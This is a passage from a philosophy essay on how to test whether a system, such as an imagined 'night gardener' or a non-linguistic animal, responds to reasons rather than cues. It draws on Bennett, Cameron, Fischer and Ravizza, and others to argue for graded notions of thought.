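Plants also droop when their roots are waterlogged, so we can change the reason and keep the cue. Suppose we put out ten drooping plants, five of them dry and five soaked. If the gardener waters only the five dry ones, it can't be guided by the droop alone. Choosing five at random, it would get this right once in 252 tries. Bennett proposes a similar test for an animal that gives a certain call whenever a black patch covers at least 1 per cent of a clear sky. To find out whether the patch simply triggers the call, we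 present the patch in other circumstances. If the animal still calls when the patch is obviously a toy kite, it is more likely that the patch simply triggers the call.

But we can't keep every cue the same. If the dry and soaked plants were exactly alike to the gardener's senses, it couldn't tell them apart even if it responded to reasons. So a failure is evidence against responsiveness to reasons only if the gardener could have noticed the difference, perhaps from the weight of the pots. A success isn't conclusive either, because the gardener may just be watering whatever is in a light pot.

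We deal with that by changing the cue and keeping the reason, as in the leopard test. We put dry soil in a heavy stone pot, add a thirsty cactus that never droops, and leave a sign beside another plant saying that nobody has watered it since Monday. If the gardener handles all of these cases and many more, no short stimulus-response rule will explain what it does.

A system that responds to reasons might still use many separate mechanisms to do so. Bennett imagines discovering that an animal's behaviour depends on thousands of mechanisms, each handling a different input and output, and that no single item inside it is responsible for the whole pattern. He is sometimes strongly inclined to say that the animal still has the belief its behaviour suggests. Interpretationists should agree, since they think that only the pattern matters.

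Next, we *make a familiar sign unreliable*. We give every pot a moisture meter and wait until the gardener relies on the meters. Then we jam those on the left-hand bench so that they always read "dry". If the gardener finds several soaked plants there and stops trusting those meters, but still trusts the working ones on the right, it has learned from their record. The right-hand bench lets us rule out a gardener that, like the timer, would have stopped anyway.

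We can also *offer a chance to inquire*. Suppose a probe shows for certain whether a plant is dry but always breaks one leaf. Watering a soaked plant costs it ten leaves, and leaving a dry one costs it four. If *p* is the probability that the plant is dry, the average losses are:

- 10(1 − *p*) leaves if the gardener waters it without checking;
- 4*p* leaves if it leaves the plant alone;
- 1 leaf if it checks first and then does the right thing.

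Checking is best when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.9. A gardener whose goal is to save leaves should therefore probe doubtful plants, leave the obvious ones alone and act on what it finds. It needn't get the limits exactly right. But if it probes every plant, or every third one, it may just be following a routine, like the wasp that keeps inspecting her burrow.

Finally, we *criticise its reasoning*. The gardener watered the fern because it was drooping and thirsty plants droop, so we leave a note pointing out that plants with rotten roots droop too. It may start to check the roots, but it might do so only because it gives in to every objection. So we also leave bad criticisms, such as that it watered the fern on a Tuesday and our last fern died on a Tuesday. The gardener should act on the good criticisms and ignore the bad ones. It should also be able to find the same fault in reasoning about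 something other than plants.

People who criticise reasoning also try to change what others think, and it is hard to show that an animal without language is trying to do this. Bennett considers an animal whose companions run, freeze, climb or dig when it calls, depending on their situation. The caller may only have learned that they don't get eaten if it calls when a predator is near, without wanting them to believe that one is near. To show that it wants to change their beliefs, Bennett thinks we would need a case where the companions' responses don't all lead to one result, such as not being eaten. If the call were about an object that they could eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts, and each used the object as it needed, we could say that the caller wanted them to believe that the object was nearby. He admits that this may be beyond any real animal, though he thinks it is too early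 to tell.

The results support different notions of responsiveness:

| Result | What it counts against | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour regularly fits a reason | Luck | According with the reason |
| Behaviour changes with the reason although the usual cue stays the same | A response to that cue alone | Sensitivity to the reason, or to something closely tied to it |
| Behaviour continues to fit the reason when the cues vary widely | A short stimulus-response rule | Responding to the reason, perhaps in fixed ways |
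| Reliance on a sign falls after it misleads | Fixed ways of using that sign | Educability |
| Checks occur when they are likely to help, and affect what happens next | A routine of checking | Inquisitiveness |
| Good criticisms change the reasoning and bad ones don't, on new subjects too | Giving in to critics, or a memorised rule | Assessing reasons, as Heal requires |
| The system looks for its own mistakes without prompting and corrects them | Dependence on critics | Holding itself to norms, as Moran requires |

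A creature doesn't have to pass these tests in order. The sailor who can no longer learn would go on trusting a jammed meter on her next voyage, but she could still criticise a passenger's argument. None of the tests would distinguish Block's look-up machine from a system that responds to reasons, so they can establish responsiveness only for someone who accepts that behaviour can show it.

### Recognising reasons in an understandable pattern

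Philosophers who work on moral responsibility have a similar problem, because they want to know how sensitive to reasons someone must be to be responsible for what she does. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter from a 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) distinguish recognising reasons from reacting to them, and argue that responsibility requires a stronger capacity to recognise reasons than to react to them.

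*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) quotes Fischer and Ravizza's full definition of reasons-responsiveness. We hold fixed the kind of mechanism that produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation, and consider what would happen in other situations. The agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to a third party who understands her values and beliefs. She must also act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

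Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate the demand for a pattern with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. He would recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. If he wouldn't recognise $6 million as a sufficient reason too, and nothing explained the difference, we would doubt that he understood the first reason. More examples don't always make someone's reasons easier to understand. McKenna imagines a woman who would help a man only if he were wearing a Yankees hat, had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic.

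This is useful for judging the night gardener, because a long list of successes should make sense together. The third party also plays much the same role as Cameron's interpreter. But we can't use the definition to explain what responding to a reason is, because Todd and Tognazzini spell out the reaction it requires as doing otherwise *for that reason*. Someone unsure whether the gardener acts for reasons would be just as unsure whether it meets the definition.

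Someone can recognise reasons well overall and still be unable to recognise a particular one. Suppose Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but not yours. If his overall pattern of recognising reasons is still understandable, he counts as responsible for slapping you, although he couldn't see the reason against it. If the pattern isn't understandable, he doesn't count as responsible for slapping someone else either, such as Jessica, although he sees that he shouldn't.

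Todd and Tognazzini find it plausible to reply that nobody can recognise some reasons of a given type without recognising the others, but they answer that Tony might be blind to pain as a reason and still recognise every other type. They suggest also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason. The same requirement makes sense in the greenhouse. A gardener that responds to dryness in every plant except orchids may still water a dry orchid, perhaps because it waters everything on that shelf. Its success with the ferns doesn't show that it watered the orchid because the orchid was dry.

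A single reaction is weak evidence too. The philosopher Alfred Mele described a man, Fred, whose fear of going out has kept him indoors for ten years and made him miss his daughter's wedding. He would have left the house only if it had been on fire. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, count Fred as morally responsible for staying at home, though they are not inclined to blame him. They hold that if a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason, it can react to all of them. Even if they are right, an interpreter who saw Fred run from a fire would learn very little about whether he would leave the house for a wedding. If he couldn't talk, she would also have to rely mostly on his actions to tell whether he recognised a wedding as a reason to go out.

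Coates and Swenson argue that responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees. Marcia, who is depressed, and Thomas, who wants to watch a film, each fail to collect a friend from the airport. Both would have gone for a million dollars. But Thomas might have gone if the film had been slightly duller, while Marcia's situation would have had to be very different. They therefore consider Marcia less responsive and less to blame. Recognition of reasons also comes in degrees, since a healthy 14-year-old usually grasps fewer moral reasons than an adult, and less consistently.

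Some things that matter to responsibility don't matter to thought. A creature could act on its beliefs without recognising any moral reasons. Fischer and Ravizza also make responsibility depend on history, so two people may be equally out of control through drink but only one of them responsible for what he does. They also require a responsible agent to see himself as responsible. This resembles Moran's condition, but they offer it as a condition on being responsible for an action, not on having reasons for one.

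### Grades of thought

Cameron also uses more than one standard, but hers differ in kind. A static pattern of behaviour that we can interpret corresponds to a very basic notion of a point of view. A system with this kind of point of view can prosper or fail to prosper, and we can see it as having projects and thoughts that guide it in pursuing them. Learning and creative thought extend this basic notion, and self-awareness and explicit attention to norms of reasoning extend it further.

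This is why she sees no need to decide which of these is *the* notion of thought. She uses "rationality" for whatever makes interpretation possible, so if we can interpret some static patterns, interpretationism by itself gives her no reason to demand more than such a pattern.

On her view, the grades are connected by the broad purpose she gives to interpretation, since each grade makes more kinds of relationship possible. If a creature has only a basic point of view, we might learn what it fears and help it escape. If it can learn, we can also teach it. If it can assess its own reasoning, we can ask its advice, argue with it about that advice and plan something together.

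How fully we can take up a creature's point of view depends partly on how much it can show through its behaviour. Cameron thinks a creature without language can imagine things, for example when it acts them out in play. But an orangutan almost certainly couldn't make up a story that included the characters' thoughts, because nothing it does could show this. The sea animal has only three ways of escaping, so its behaviour shows even less. We can say it avoids the spider, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it thinks of the spider as an animal.

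Cameron suggests that this purpose might also help settle when we should attribute thoughts. She agrees with Dennett that the answer could depend on what we gain by attributing them. But for her the gain includes projects that no other perspective makes possible, as well as predictions that a cleverer observer could get from physics.

Benefiting from treating something as a thinker can't be enough by itself to make it one. A child who treats her teddy bear as a thinker gains games and a kind of companionship that she wouldn't get by treating it as cloth. Cameron can answer that the bear does nothing to interpret. But then whether the bear thinks depends on whether it can be interpreted, and the purposes only explain why we care about this and why the grades belong together.

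### Is this only a choice of words?

Cameron says that whether to add anything to her basic account is "to some extent a matter of taste". To check whether a dispute is only about a word, we can stop using the word and see what disagreement is left. Suppose she and a defender of Bennett agree about everything that one of his frozen animals would do. It detects leopards in hundreds of ways and escapes in hundreds more, but it never learns. If both are interpretationists and neither may say "thought" or "belief", they will have very little left to argue about. Someone who thinks that beliefs are inner states could still ask whether the animal has the same kind of state as we do.

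The grades are still useful. A country can let people drive at 17 and vote at 18 without deciding when they *really* become adults, but it would be a mistake to let someone vote because she is old enough to drive. Similarly, showing that the frozen animal has a basic point of view doesn't show that we could teach it anything, and showing that a dog can learn doesn't show that we could reason with it. People who use one word for all three may treat evidence for one as evidence for another without noticing.

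Cameron's graded answer is not neutral between the original proposals, though. Davidson thinks that a creature without the idea of error has no beliefs at all. If he were right, no creature would belong to the lower grades. So the graded answer can't replace the arguments about Davidson's condition, and only someone who already finds his arguments for it unconvincing can accept that answer.

### Could the lowest grade merely accord with reasons?

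A defender of Bennett might allow Cameron her use of "point of view" but insist that static patterns only *accord* with reasons. That is true of some static patterns. The sea animal, for example, would still swim up to a spider that was plainly dead and drifting on a current. Its pattern is regular and successful enough to interpret, but three triggers explain it just as well. Responding to reasons takes more than that, so the lowest grade should require a creature to cope with changes in both the reason and the cues.

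The frozen animal can do this with leopards. If growls came to mean only a harmless bird, the animal would still climb a tree whenever it heard a growl, so the defender may object that the growl is merely a trigger. But an educable animal has a similar limitation. A hunter could play it recordings of growls for a week, and on the eighth day it might ignore a real leopard. It would be responding to the growls' recent unreliability, but not to the fact that someone had been faking them. A person who knew about the hunter would do better, though she too would have ways of weighing evidence that she couldn't revise.

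It's better to say which reasons a creature responds to than to conclude from a limit like this that it responds to none. Every finite creature has such limits, so that conclusion would apply to all of them. The frozen animal responds to the presence of a leopard but not to evidence that growls have become misleading. The educable animal responds to both but can't allow for the hunter.

Someone who sides with Heal will say that the animal must also *take* the growl to support the conclusion that a leopard is near. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, offers a possible middle way, arguing that work on rational dispositions and experiments on reasoning help to outline an unreflective notion of taking premises to support a conclusion. The frozen animal might do this if it stopped climbing when it saw that the growl came from a bird, even if it would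 climb again at the next growl. It would be treating the growl as evidence that can be outweighed, without having the concept of evidence.

The animal itself registers the growl and is trying to get away, and given both, climbing is the right thing to do. A defender of Moran could object that this still describes the animal's reasons from our standpoint rather than its own. But to deny that the animal has a reason of its own, he has to rely on the disputed claim that only a creature that means to be guided by good reasons can have any. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that we can't sensibly ask the animal to justify itself, or blame it for climbing when it didn't need to.
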